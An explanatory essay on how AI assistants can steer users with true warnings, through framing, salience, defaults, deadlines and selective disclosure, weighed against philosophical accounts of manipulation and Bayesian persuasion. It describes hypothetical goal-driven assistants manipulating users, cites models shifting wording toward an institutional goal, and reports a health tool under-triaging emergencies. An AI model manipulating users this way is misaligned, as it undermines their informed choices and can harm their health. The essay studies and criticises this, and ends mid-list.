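# Framing, Salience and Nudging in True Warnings from AI Systems

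## How a true warning can move people without informing them

A warning tells someone about a danger in time to act on it. AI systems give many warnings, since people ask chatbots about symptoms, medicines and money, and an honest answer often contains bad news. People usually judge these answers by whether they are true, but two warnings can contain the same accurate facts and lead readers to different decisions because one begins with the worst outcome, sets a deadline, or puts the recommended action one tap away. Psychologists and behavioural economists have long studied these effects in leaflets, labels and forms written once for everyone. But an AI system can write each warning for a single reader, and its developer may have given it a goal.

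### The painkiller warning

The painkiller warning is an invented case. A user who takes a blood thinner has also started taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and asks an AI health assistant whether the combination is safe. Adding the painkiller raises the yearly risk of serious bleeding from 2 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. The assistant could answer in any of five ways, none of which contains a false statement.

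| Version | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Of 1,000 people on your blood thinner, about 2 have a serious bleed each year. With this painkiller added, about 4 do." |
| Doubling | "This painkiller doubles your risk of serious bleeding." |
| Story | The plain figures, beside a true and vivid account of a patient who took both medicines and nearly bled to death |
| Deadline | "Decide tonight. Each day on both medicines adds risk." |
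| Preselected | The plain figures above a short list of options, with "Stop the painkiller" already ticked |

The invented figures are much lower than real ones and are not medical guidance. *Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk*, an analysis of UK patients on blood thinners, found about 17 major bleeds per 1,000 person-years without an anti-inflammatory painkiller and 45 with one (a person-year is one person followed for one year).

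The doubling version has a real counterpart in a study of 51,794 Danish patients on blood thinners by researchers at Aarhus University Hospital. The European Society of Cardiology's press release on the study reported that the risk of a bleed was 2.09 times as high with painkillers overall, 1.79 times with ibuprofen and 4.1 times with naproxen. The release left out the absolute rates, which were in the study. Hospitals diagnosed 3.5 bleeds per 100 person-years without painkillers and 6.3 with them, or one extra bleed for every 36 patients treated for a year, compared with one for every 500 in the invented case. "Doubles your risk" describes both cases about equally well, although the added risk is about fourteen times as great in the Danish data.

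### Evidence, presentation and the terms that go with them

*Evidence* is the part of a message that bears on whether the danger is real, how likely it is and how bad it would be. *Presentation* is everything else about the message, including its wording, order, images, colour and timing, and the options beside it. The plain version comes closest to pure evidence, but it has a presentation too. Somebody had to choose 1,000 people rather than 100 and a year rather than a month, and decide to put the lower figure first. Every message involves such choices, so a rule against all presentation would prevent the assistant from saying anything.

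A *framing effect* occurs when a different description of the same facts changes what people choose. In the standard demonstration, from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two treatments for 600 people with a deadly disease, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble. The certain treatment was chosen by 72 per cent of people when they were told it would save 200 lives, but by only 22 per cent when they were told that 400 people would die, which is the same outcome. The equivalent for the painkiller would be to tell the user that 996 people in 1,000 get through the year without a serious bleed. The "doubles" version does more than change the frame, because it omits the starting risk. A reader can work out the doubling from the plain figures, but not the reverse.

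*Salience* is how strongly something draws attention compared with what surrounds it. The patient's story is far more salient than the two numbers next to it, but one case adds almost nothing to what the numbers already show about likelihood. The story may help the reader understand how bad a serious bleed is, and to that extent it is evidence, so a single paragraph can be part evidence and part presentation. The deadline version makes time salient. Its factual half is correct, but with these figures one more day on both medicines adds a risk of about 1 in 180,000, which gives the user little reason to decide tonight rather than on Thursday.

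*Choice architecture* is the way options are arranged, including defaults, order and the effort each option takes. A *nudge* is a change in choice architecture or presentation that shifts behaviour without removing options or making them much harder or more expensive to choose. The preselected version is a standard example. It gives the same evidence as the plain version, but a user who wants to keep the painkiller has to tap once more. Such small differences can have large effects. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) cite organ donation, where registrations rise greatly when people have to opt out instead of opting in, because of inertia and the effort of leaving a default.

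Language models already adjust presentation to suit a goal. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Each model wrote one summary under a neutral instruction and another under one that gave it an institutional role and an objective, such as raising enrolment. The models hardly ever dropped the unfavourable facts. On a measure where one missing fact in a scenario counts for a third, the balance of facts included moved by about 0.03 at most for any model, and not at all for GPT-5.4. Favourable facts appeared earlier in the text, and the wording changed most. A judging model scored each stated fact 1 if its wording favoured the goal, 0 if neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal, and the average rose by between 0.15 and 0.30. Writing "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900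 is the kind of change that raised the score.

These results apply only partly to warnings. The objectives were typically adoption, enrolment or acceptance, so the models leaned towards reassurance. An assistant with the goal of getting people off a painkiller would presumably lean the other way. The benchmark also scores texts without measuring their effect on readers' decisions.

### A planner with a model of its listener

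A planner is a system that predicts what would follow from each action open to it and picks the one that scores best on its objective. When the outcome depends on what a person decides, the planner needs some model of that person. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) contains a simple one. The listener starts with a belief b₀(s), a probability for each possible state of the world s. A message m arrives, and the listener updates:

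b₁(s) ∝ π̂(m | s) × b₀(s)

The term π̂(m | s) is the listener's estimate of how likely the speaker would be to send m if s were true. The listener then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the new belief b₁. To estimate a message's effect, the model assumes a naive listener, who assigns probability 1 − ε to any stated fact being true, where ε is small. The assumption covers only stated facts, and this listener does not ask why a fact is missing.

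To apply this model to the painkiller user with made-up numbers, we can assume the user values the pain relief enough to give it up only if the drug adds at least 5 serious bleeds per 1,000 people a year. The plain version gives the increase as 2, so the user keeps taking the drug. But if the user had vaguely assumed, before asking, that the risk on a blood thinner alone was 10 in 1,000, "doubles your risk" implies a rise from 10 to 20, and the user stops. A planner that scores a point whenever a user stops will send the doubling version. It doesn't need to state anything false, because the user's wrong guess about the starting risk makes the increase seem large enough to stop.

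That arithmetic explains only the doubling version. A listener who reasoned perfectly would treat the preselected version exactly like the plain one and would barely react to the story. Those two versions work through attention and inertia, which a planner can exploit if its model of people includes them. Training can produce the same behaviour without an explicit model of anyone's beliefs. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour raises its reward in training. They argue that systems trained on clicks or human approval may learn to manipulate even if no designer intended it. An assistant rewarded for how many users follow its advice could arrive at the deadline version by trial and error.

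Some evidence suggests that models can plan how to influence what others believe. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave six models goals for what characters in a simulated setting should believe. The models pursued these goals without conversation, by moving objects and sending characters from room to room. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants. All the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on a false-belief task were about a sixth of the odds on a true-belief task. The researchers take this as a good sign for alignment, and it may be one if the concern is lying. It is less reassuring about true warnings, which may steer people without creating any false belief. The tasks were also small puzzles,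 very different from a conversation with a worried patient.

### Two bans and the dilemma between them

A first attempt to restrain such a planner might be to ban false statements, but all five versions of the painkiller warning comply with that ban. In a starker example from Carroll and colleagues, a person who wants to keep someone off a plane tells them about recent crashes, all real. The ban also leaves the planner's objective unchanged. If the planner still gains from each user who stops the painkiller, it will look for gains in wording, timing and defaults, which the ban still allows. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty in training, where rewarding a model for true outputs can inadvertently reward deception that is harder to detect.

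The opposite approach forbids the planner to influence what the user believes. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed a precise version of a related idea. They call a part of the world "delicate" when it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage through deliberate action, and they suggest political beliefs as an example. Their method diagrams the chains of cause and effect from the system's action to its reward. Training counts only the effects that reach the reward without passing through the delicate part.

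For the painkiller warning the diagram is short:

message → user's belief → user's decision → bleeding

If the user's belief is treated as delicate, the calculation ignores the path through it, which is the only way a sentence on a screen can affect anyone's blood. Every message, including the plain warning, then scores the same as silence. The method still allows influence as a side effect, but it removes the planner's reason to warn. A literal ban would go further and make the plain warning a violation. In fairness to Farquhar and colleagues, their main example is a content recommender, where nobody asked for users' preferences to shift, whereas a user wants a warning to change what they believe.

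Carroll and colleagues raise the same objection to proposals that class all intentional influence as manipulation. A system that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more would count as manipulative under these proposals, but it would be useless if it stopped trying to change what pupils believe. They add that people can consent to influence. A user who asks whether two medicines are safe together has surely consented to hear the answer.

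So the first ban, which checks only the sentences, allows all five versions, and the second, which checks only whether a belief changed, blocks them all. The plain version differs from the rest in how it changes the user's mind or behaviour, and a constraint based on that difference is harder to write than either ban.

### Whether a warning works and whether it respects the person

A warning can succeed and still wrong the person who receives it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) objects to manipulation because it fails to respect the user's autonomy and, separately, because it may cause harm.

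How well a warning works can be measured in at least two ways. *Comprehension* is how well people understand the danger after reading, and *adherence* is the share who do what the warning recommends. The preselected version could easily raise adherence without changing comprehension. Higher adherence is not always better, either. A user with severe arthritis might reasonably accept 2 extra bleeds per 1,000 in exchange for a year with less pain. If a warning frightens this user off the drug, they lose that pain relief, and a count of prevented bleeds does not include the loss.

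Whether a warning respects the person depends partly on what counts as manipulation, and definitions differ. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses the word only for influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. It treats nudging as related but distinct, so the preselected version is not manipulation merely because it has a default. Carroll and colleagues allow that a paternalistic nudge might be a beneficial manipulation. They also mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which give the viewer no new information but still do not seem clearly manipulative. This suggests that the story version is not automatically wrong for going beyond the evidence.

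A designer who responds to these risks by choosing the mildest wording available can also harm people. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, which about 40 million people were using daily within weeks of its launch, according to OpenAI. Researchers gave it 60 clinical scenarios, each in 16 variations. It under-triaged more than half of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than physicians judged necessary. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

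Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the headline rate of 51.6 per cent rests on 33 of 64 responses to variants of just four cases. They put the basic form of those cases to six other models, though not to ChatGPT Health. With the original prompt, which demanded a single-letter answer, 8 of 48 responses were too mild. When the models answered patient-style messages in free text, the rate rose to half, but every response counted as a failure told the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring treated as short of an emergency. It is therefore unclear how often health assistants underplay real emergencies. The asthma exchange is still a clear example of how it happens, since the explanation contained the evidence and the recommendation contradicted it. A patient who skims the explanation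 and follows the advice is no better off than one who never saw the evidence.

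## Deciding what counts as manipulation when nothing said is false

A rule that separates the plain painkiller warning from the other four versions needs some account of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. In the standard bioethics scheme, as Blumenthal-Barby reported in *Between Reason and Coercion* (2012), rational persuasion works by reason and argument, coercion works by irresistible threats, and manipulation is everything in between. This definition is very broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), last revised in March 2026, gives the example of someone who dresses up for a job interview. One smart outfit is poor evidence of what a person is like from day to day, so this is not persuasion by reasons, but it would be odd to call it manipulation.

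Philosophers have proposed several narrower accounts, each of which explains some cases well and misses others. Most depend on what the influencer is trying to do. To apply them to the painkiller warning, we can suppose that the developer rewards the assistant whenever a user stops taking the painkiller.

### Influence that the user does not notice

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. "Covertly" means that the person is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Persuasion and coercion are open by comparison, since people usually know when someone is arguing with or threatening them.

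The preselected version probably counts as manipulation on this definition, even though the tick is in plain view. Susser and colleagues consider a cafeteria that puts healthy dishes at eye level plausibly manipulative, although customers can see the food, because the placement works outside their awareness and relies on a bias. They do not object to nutrition labels, which help people slow down and choose with better information, and the plain version is much like a nutrition label.

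The doubling version is harder to classify because whether it manipulates depends on the reader. A user who thinks to ask "double what?" sees at once that the baseline is missing, but other users may never notice. The story and the deadline influence users mostly in the open, since users can see that the story is frightening and that the deadline is hurrying them, even if they misjudge how strongly either one affects them.

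Nagging is a hard case for this account. If the assistant resends the plain figures every morning until the user gives up the painkiller, the user knows exactly what is going on, but the repetition still seems manipulative. Susser and colleagues answer a similar objection about open guilt-tripping. They suspect that the guilt-tripper usually tried to hide the tactic and failed, and they add that people who know about an influence can allow for it when they decide. This is a fair reply about guilt trips, but a nag isn't trying to hide anything. Other philosophers have suggested that only the intention has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a teenager whose intention is obvious when nagging a parent for a new phone.

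Requiring manipulation to be hidden also creates a practical problem. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that exposing manipulation would then make it disappear, which shifts the job of combating it from the manipulator to the victim. A developer could stop the preselected version from counting as manipulative by adding a line of small print that explains why the box is ticked. Some users would read the line and still not bother to tap, so disclosure can be only one test among several. Klenk's example is the "roach motel", a service so tiring to cancel that customers give up even though they know what is happening.

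### Beliefs, attention and emotions that fall short

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a different account in 1996. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make them fall short of these ideals. A person falls short by believing something false, by attending too much to something that matters less for the choice at hand, or by feeling an emotion that does not fit the situation. Philosophers call this a trickery account because it treats lying as one form of a broader kind of trickery. Only the ideal for belief concerns truth, so someone can manipulate another person's attention or emotions with a message that contains nothing false.

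A true message can even fail the ideal for belief. A user who overestimates their starting risk will also overestimate the increase when told that something "doubles your risk". The deadline version fails on attention because it focuses the user on the passing of time, even though one more day adds very little risk. It also fails on emotion if the user feels more urgency than this risk justifies. The story version draws attention to one patient and away from the two figures that show how likely a bleed is. Some fear of a serious bleed is fitting, but it is unclear how much fear an extra 2 in 1,000 justifies.

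Noggle applied this idea to nudges in *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018). A nudge that makes a fact more salient is manipulative if it makes the fact more prominent than its true relevance and importance deserve, but not if it merely highlights something true and important. Putting the bleeding figures in bold at the top of a long answer about dosage would not be manipulative, because a user ought to notice them. Filling most of the screen with an account of one patient's haemorrhage probably would be. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires a scale for how much of a user's attention a given risk deserves, and it is not obvious how to set one.

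The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses graphic pictures of the harms of smoking as a counterexample to the view that all non-rational influence is manipulation. Noggle's account handles this case well, because his ideals suggest why the pictures seem acceptable. A smoker can know that cigarettes cause cancer and feel nothing about it, and a picture that makes the smoker's fear proportionate to the danger corrects this. Only experiments can show whether the pictures have this effect. By the same reasoning, a picture that is proportionate to the dangers of smoking could be too frightening for a painkiller that causes 2 extra bleeds per 1,000 people a year.

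Anne Barnhill accepts most of this but adds the condition that falling short must typically, or probably in the present case, go against the person's own interests. This matters a great deal for health warnings. If an exaggerated fear leads a user with only mild aches and little to lose to stop, the warning is manipulation under Noggle's 1996 account but may not be under Barnhill's. If the user has severe arthritis and loses a year of pain relief, it could be manipulation under both. Under Barnhill's condition, an assistant would need to know a good deal about users before anyone could say whether it had manipulated them, and a developer confident of acting for users' good could excuse almost anything.

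The preselected version is a bigger problem for the trickery account. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* discusses a school cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that pupils will choose healthy options. The manager has no particular wish for their attention to go wrong. If it does, that is a side effect, whereas Noggle's definition requires an attempt to make it go wrong. Similarly, the ticked box may work through inertia alone, leaving the user with accurate beliefs and no unfitting emotion.

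Nagging does not seem to involve a faulty belief or emotion either. In a 2025 book, Noggle widened the account to define manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty mental state or an akratic choice, meaning a choice against one's own better judgement. On this view, a user who still thinks the painkiller is worth the risk, but stops taking it to end the morning messages, has made an akratic choice. A user who leaves the tick in place out of laziness may have made one too. Pressure may not always work this way, because the nagged user might have sensibly decided that peace in the mornings is worth more than the painkiller.

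### Interference with reasons, and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes three philosophers who define manipulation by what it does to a person's reasoning. Jason Hanna defines it as intentionally using non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Moti Gorin calls it influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Massimo Renzo describes it as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason.

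Renzo's final clause covers the preselected version better than the trickery account does. Suppose a user ought to stop taking the painkiller and does, but only because the box was already ticked. The outcome is right and protects the user's interests, but the bleeding risk was not the user's reason for stopping. The deadline version interferes in a more familiar way, since a user who has to decide tonight cannot wait to ask a pharmacist tomorrow. The story may or may not be manipulative under Hanna's definition. It worsens deliberation if it draws the user's attention away from the figures, and improves it if the user had no idea what a serious bleed was like.

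The weakness of these accounts is that people have many kinds of reasons, and it is unclear which should count. In a clinical guideline, avoiding a bleed might be the most important reason, while the arthritic user might care more about being able to climb the stairs. A frightening story moves the user toward the reasons in the guideline and away from their own, so a judge has to decide which reasons to use before applying the test. For a warning about the user's own body, the user's reasons seem the better choice, provided the user understands the risk.

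In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King place manipulation between persuasion and coercion. In their example, a physician makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but feels intimidated and agrees to take it for the sake of a better relationship with the doctor. The patient could have refused, but the pressure made refusing awkward.

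If manipulation is pressure, nagging clearly counts and the smoking pictures clearly don't, because they do not penalise anyone who keeps smoking. Most of the painkiller versions don't count either. *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* concludes that changes in salience do not seem manipulative on this account, so the story version would not count. The doubling version also adds no pressure, and the preselected version adds only the effort of one tap. The deadline sounds like pressure, but the only bad consequence it mentions is the risk of bleeding, which exists whether or not the assistant brings it up. A warning always reports a bad consequence of carrying on. It becomes pressure when the assistant adds another, for example by expressing disappointment or by refusing to discuss anything else until the user agrees. Klenk imagines a health assistant that adds shame by telling a user "You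 should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal".

Few writers who discuss pressure think all manipulation consists of it, so an obvious option is to combine the accounts and count an influence as manipulation if it meets any one of them. Klenk reports that Kenton and colleagues did this for language agents in 2021, with a definition that covers influence that bypasses rationality, tricks or pressures. A combined definition appeals to a safety team because it misses fewer cases. Klenk objects that it also produces the false alarms of each part, and that the parts need different remedies. A disclaimer, for example, may help against hidden influence but do nothing about pressure.

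### Choosing whatever works

Klenk's own account looks for what the cases have in common and finds it in the influencer's carelessness. A manipulator picks a method because it is effective, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. In *Interpersonal Manipulation* this becomes two conditions, and an influencer who breaks either one is manipulating:

1. If the method had not revealed to the person reasons for doing what the influencer wants, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
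2. The method the influencer chooses would in fact reveal reasons to the person.

"Revealing reasons" means making it more likely that someone acts on reasons because they recognise them. Both emotion and argument can do this, so the smoking pictures are acceptable if the campaigners chose them to help smokers grasp the harm and they do help. The nag fails the first condition, because a nag would use any other method that worked.

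An assistant that aims only to maximise the number of users who stop taking the painkiller breaks the first condition in all five versions of the warning, even the plain one. It sent the accurate figures because they were the most effective message for this user, and it would have sent something empty if that had worked better. Klenk discusses a politician who cares nothing about the environment but wins votes with good arguments for protecting it, and counts the voters as manipulated even though they respond to real reasons. By contrast, an assistant that chose the story because it seemed likely to help the user understand a serious bleed would meet the first condition, and whether it met the second would depend on whether the story helped.

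It seems harsh to say that a user who received the plain figures was manipulated, since that user has everything needed to make a good decision and it is hard to say what is wrong with the message itself. The verdict makes more sense as a description of the system, which will send the next user the doubling version if that works better. The account also allows an assistant to have a goal. In Klenk's example, a marketer puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine. The marketer can avoid manipulating readers without caring about every reader's aims. Similarly, an assistant may aim to get people off a dangerous combination of drugs, as long as it uses only methods that show them why.

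### The argument that framing is unavoidable

Defenders of nudges often reply to all these accounts that nobody can present a choice neutrally. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and if she gives both, one has to come first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of the nudge, argued that people who design choices cannot help influencing them and may as well do so for the good. Defenders conclude that, since some frame is unavoidable, choosing one deliberately cannot be manipulative.

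People always face some unintended non-rational influence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this does not by itself justify using such influence on purpose. In its example, Jones is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Jones was bound to bump into some passengers, but that plainly does not excuse bumping the rival on purpose.

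Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, sets out a more careful version of the defence:

1. All the influences that a nudge exerts are of a kind that would have been present without it.
2. An intervention does not wrong people if all its influences on their choices are of a kind that would have been present anyway.
3. Therefore the nudge does not wrong them.

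Douglas discusses two differences between accidental and deliberate influence that may matter morally. One is intention, since a calculated arrangement of shelves arguably imposes someone's will and an accidental one does not. The other is direction, since healthy food could have ended up at eye level by chance but probably would not have without the nudge. Similarly, an assistant with no goal might put the higher bleeding figure first for some users and last for others, while one that gains from each user who stops will always put it where it frightens people most.

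Defenders can deny that these differences always matter. Douglas responds by imagining a cafeteria that sprays a safe drug into the air to give customers a mild desire for vegetables. Body chemistry already affects everyone's choices, so the spray also replaces accidental influences with deliberate ones of a similar kind. He argues that anyone who excuses the shelves for this reason must also excuse the spray, which many people would find wrong.

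The subway reply shows that inevitability is no excuse, but it does not show that deliberate framing is wrong. A passenger who shoves someone clear of a closing door also bumps them on purpose. Jones's bump was wrong because of its purpose and what it did to the rival. The argument from unavoidable framing also applies only to choices an assistant has to make, such as which figure to put first. An assistant can easily avoid leaving out the starting risk, inventing a deadline or ticking a box in advance, so the argument does not justify the doubling, deadline and preselected versions.

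### Whose view of the reasons decides

Philosophers who think that manipulation works through faulty mental states or bad reasons also disagree about the standard for judging what is faulty. Noggle, writing in 1996, and Claudia Mills use the influencer's own view. On their accounts, a manipulator offers what he or she takes to be a bad reason, much as a liar says what he or she takes to be false. Hanna argues that the standard is the objective facts. Barnhill thinks that ordinary usage is inconsistent about this.

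The two answers differ when the influencer is wrong. Suppose the assistant's estimate of the daily bleeding risk is a thousand times too high, and it sends the deadline version on that basis. If manipulation depends on the influencer's view, the assistant has made an honest mistake. If it depends on the facts, the urgency was unjustified and the message may be manipulative. Now suppose the estimate is far too low, and the assistant uses a frightening story that happens to produce the right amount of fear. The assistant has caused more fear than its own estimate warrants, but judged by the facts, nothing has gone wrong.

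For an AI system, the influencer's view is often unavailable. Nobody may know what the system represents about the risk, or whether it has anything that deserves to be called a view. The objective standard is easier to use because a judge can look up bleeding rates without examining the model. But it doesn't distinguish honest errors from calculated ones, which need different repairs because better data fixes a wrong estimate but doesn't fix an assistant that benefits from frightening users.

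The same difficulty affects the requirement of intention in most of the definitions above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and layouts and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour. Such an algorithm could easily settle on tactics that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. One could respond that manipulation needs no intention, or that the algorithm does not manipulate because it has none. The entry says that many readers are likely to find both responses unappealing. Other philosophers say that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or blame a designer who took too little care. Marcia Baron makes a related point about people, who in her view can manipulate by aiming to get their way and being reckless about how, even if they are unaware of that aim.

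Carelessness seems the most useful idea here because it does not depend on finding a plan to deceive. Klenk suggests asking about the function of a message instead of the intention behind it. A message functions manipulatively when it serves to produce a behaviour and revealing reasons is no part of its function. To detect this, Klenk proposes comparing what the system said with what it would have said to the same user if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A gap between the two is a sign of indifference. Giannouris and colleagues' experiment already has roughly this form. Each model summarised the same facts under a neutral instruction and again with an institutional goal, although a neutral instruction is not quite an instruction to reveal reasons.

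Klenk acknowledges a risk that every generative system will count as manipulative, since a program that only predicts text never aims to reveal reasons. That would make the label useless. The comparison avoids part of this problem because it depends on differences in output, so a system whose goal doesn't change its warnings would show no sign of indifference.

### Working without an agreed definition

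Cass Sunstein has changed how he describes manipulation. His 2015 draft *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* counts words or actions as manipulative when they do too little to get people to stop and think before choosing. The ticked box could easily meet that description. *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, a summary of his 2025 book *Manipulation*, describes it as trickery that prevents people from exercising their capacity for deliberation, for example by stirring emotions or burying key terms in fine print. The preselected version seems less likely to count as manipulation under this wording, since a tick does not prevent anyone from thinking. "Decide tonight" comes closer because it cuts deliberation short.

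The 2025 book also proposes a legal right against manipulation and applies it to AI, among other subjects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is enough to identify the forms governments should regulate. The philosophical dispute continues. De Marco and Davies announced in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* a September 2026 issue in which Noggle and Shlomo Cohen debate their rival accounts, with responses from four other authors to follow in March 2027. Cohen thinks manipulation has no strict definition and is not even typically bad.

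Most philosophers think there is a presumption against manipulation, but that strong enough reasons can outweigh it. A frightening message might be justified if it gets someone whose breathing is failing to hospital, though a plain message would still have been better if it would have worked. An AI system can almost always give a plain warning, so a developer who wants to justify something stronger should have evidence that the plain one fails.

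Barnhill has argued that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that provoked the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. Someone judging a warning can use the accounts this way, as questions that each need different information.

| Account | Question about the warning | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
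| Hidden influence | Could this user easily work out what is affecting the decision? Does the message exploit a weakness or correct one? | The message, the screen around it and some knowledge of the reader |
| Trickery | Is the user left with a false belief, with attention on something minor, or with fear that does not fit the danger? | The true risks, and what readers believe and feel afterwards |
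| Interference with reasons | Does the message make the user reason worse, or do the right thing for the wrong reason? | What the user cares about, and the user's own explanation of the decision |
| Pressure | Does the assistant add a cost for refusing, beyond the danger itself? | The whole conversation, including reminders and replies to a refusal |
| Carelessness | Would the system have sent a message that revealed nothing, if it had worked as well? | The system's training objective, and its warnings to the same user under a different goal |

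## Choosing which true facts to state

An assistant has to decide whether to mention a fact before it decides how to word it. An answer can't include everything known about a drug, so leaving facts out is not wrong in itself. But a biased selection of true facts can move a reader from 50% confidence in a claim to near certainty, and the reader may have no way of noticing the bias.

### How selection moves a trusting reader

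Suppose ten facts bear on whether a danger is real. Five favour danger by 2 to 1, meaning that each would be twice as likely to turn up if the danger were real as if it were not. The other five favour safety by the same ratio. If the facts are independent, a reader can combine them by multiplying:

odds of danger after reading = odds before × ratio for each stated fact

A reader who starts at 50 per cent has odds of 1 to 1. Seeing all ten facts multiplies those odds by 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1, so the reader stays at 50 per cent. Seeing only the five alarming facts multiplies them by 2⁵, which raises the odds to 32 to 1, or about 97 per cent. This reader behaves like the naive listener in the planner's model.

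Adding one or two facts from the other side makes the message look fairer but changes the result very little.

| Reassuring facts stated beside the five alarming ones | Reader's belief that the danger is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 50% |

The multiplication also gives the wrong answer when facts overlap. If all five alarming facts come from the same group of patients, together they may provide little more evidence than one fact, which would raise the reader's estimate only to 67 per cent. A reader who treats them as five separate findings still ends up at 97 per cent.

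*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, points out that training exposes a model to far more knowledge than any one person has, including little-known facts that can win an argument. A model that finds ten alarming facts of this strength can raise the trusting reader's probability to 99.9 per cent, even if ten equally strong reassuring facts exist. This breadth of knowledge can also help people. The review cites a study in which models weakened belief in conspiracy theories, partly because they could draw on obscure versions of the theories and the counterarguments to them. It gives the selective use of facts as an example of persuasion where there is no clear line between rational and manipulative, since every fact selected is a real reason.

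### An alarm that steers people who know how it works

An assistant can steer readers even when they know how it selects its facts, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report the full result to a judge. The same numbers work for a hazard alarm.

Suppose the danger is real in 300 of every 1,000 cases. The user acts only if the probability of danger is at least 50 per cent, which makes sense if acting needlessly is as bad as failing to act when the danger is real. The alarm's designer wants the user to act as often as possible. Without an alarm, the user never acts, because 30 per cent is too low. With an alarm that sounds exactly when the danger is real, the user acts in 300 cases.

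The designer can double that number by making the alarm less accurate, so that it sounds in all 300 dangerous cases and also in 300 of the 700 safe ones. Half of the 600 alarms are then real, so the user correctly puts the probability of danger after an alarm at exactly 50 per cent and acts every time. When the alarm is silent, the user correctly concludes that there is no danger.

| Alarm | Chance of danger when it sounds | Cases in which the user acts | Cases in which the user decides correctly |
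|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 70% |
| Sounds only in danger | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Also sounds in 3 of 7 safe cases | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Also sounds in 4 of 7 safe cases | 43% | 0% | 70% |

The last column shows that the third alarm's user makes the right decision no more often than someone with no alarm. The designer gets all the benefit of the information, yet a check for false statements or false beliefs would find no problem. The fourth alarm shows the limit of this strategy, because with one more false alarm in every seven safe cases the user starts ignoring it.

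In general, if the danger has probability p and the user acts only when they think its probability is at least t, where t is higher than p, the designer can get the user to act in at most p/t of cases. Here that is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. For a more cautious user who acts at 40 per cent, the maximum is 75 per cent. Sensible people set a low threshold for serious dangers, so the people who take health warnings most seriously are also the easiest to over-warn.

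The result depends on the user knowing how the alarm works and on the designer being unable to hide or alter its output. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that these conditions are realistic where the law requires disclosure, or where researchers must register a drug trial before enrolling anyone. An AI assistant meets them only partly. Its developer may apply one policy to millions of conversations, but users rarely know how often the assistant warns people who are in no danger. A user who assumes that the alarm sounds only in real danger will be certain of danger after every alarm, and wrong half the time. With such a user, the designer could exceed 60 per cent by adding more false alarms, until the user learned from experience to ignore them.

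### When scepticism forces full disclosure

An older result seems to conflict with this. In 1980 Sanford Grossman argued that a sceptical buyer can force a seller to reveal everything. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gave essentially the same argument for a salesman who may conceal data about a product but may not misreport them. The buyer assumes that any missing data are as bad for the product as they could be. A salesman whose data are even slightly better than that gains by showing them, so nothing that matters stays hidden.

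If an assistant wants to alarm people, a sceptical user assumes instead that any missing fact is reassuring. A user who knows there are ten facts and sees five alarming ones concludes that the other five favour safety and returns to an estimate of 50 per cent, so the assistant gains nothing by leaving them out.

This protection needs several conditions, and users of AI assistants often lack them:

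- **The user can check the stated facts.** Milgrom suggests product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws as reasons why a salesman might be unable to misreport.
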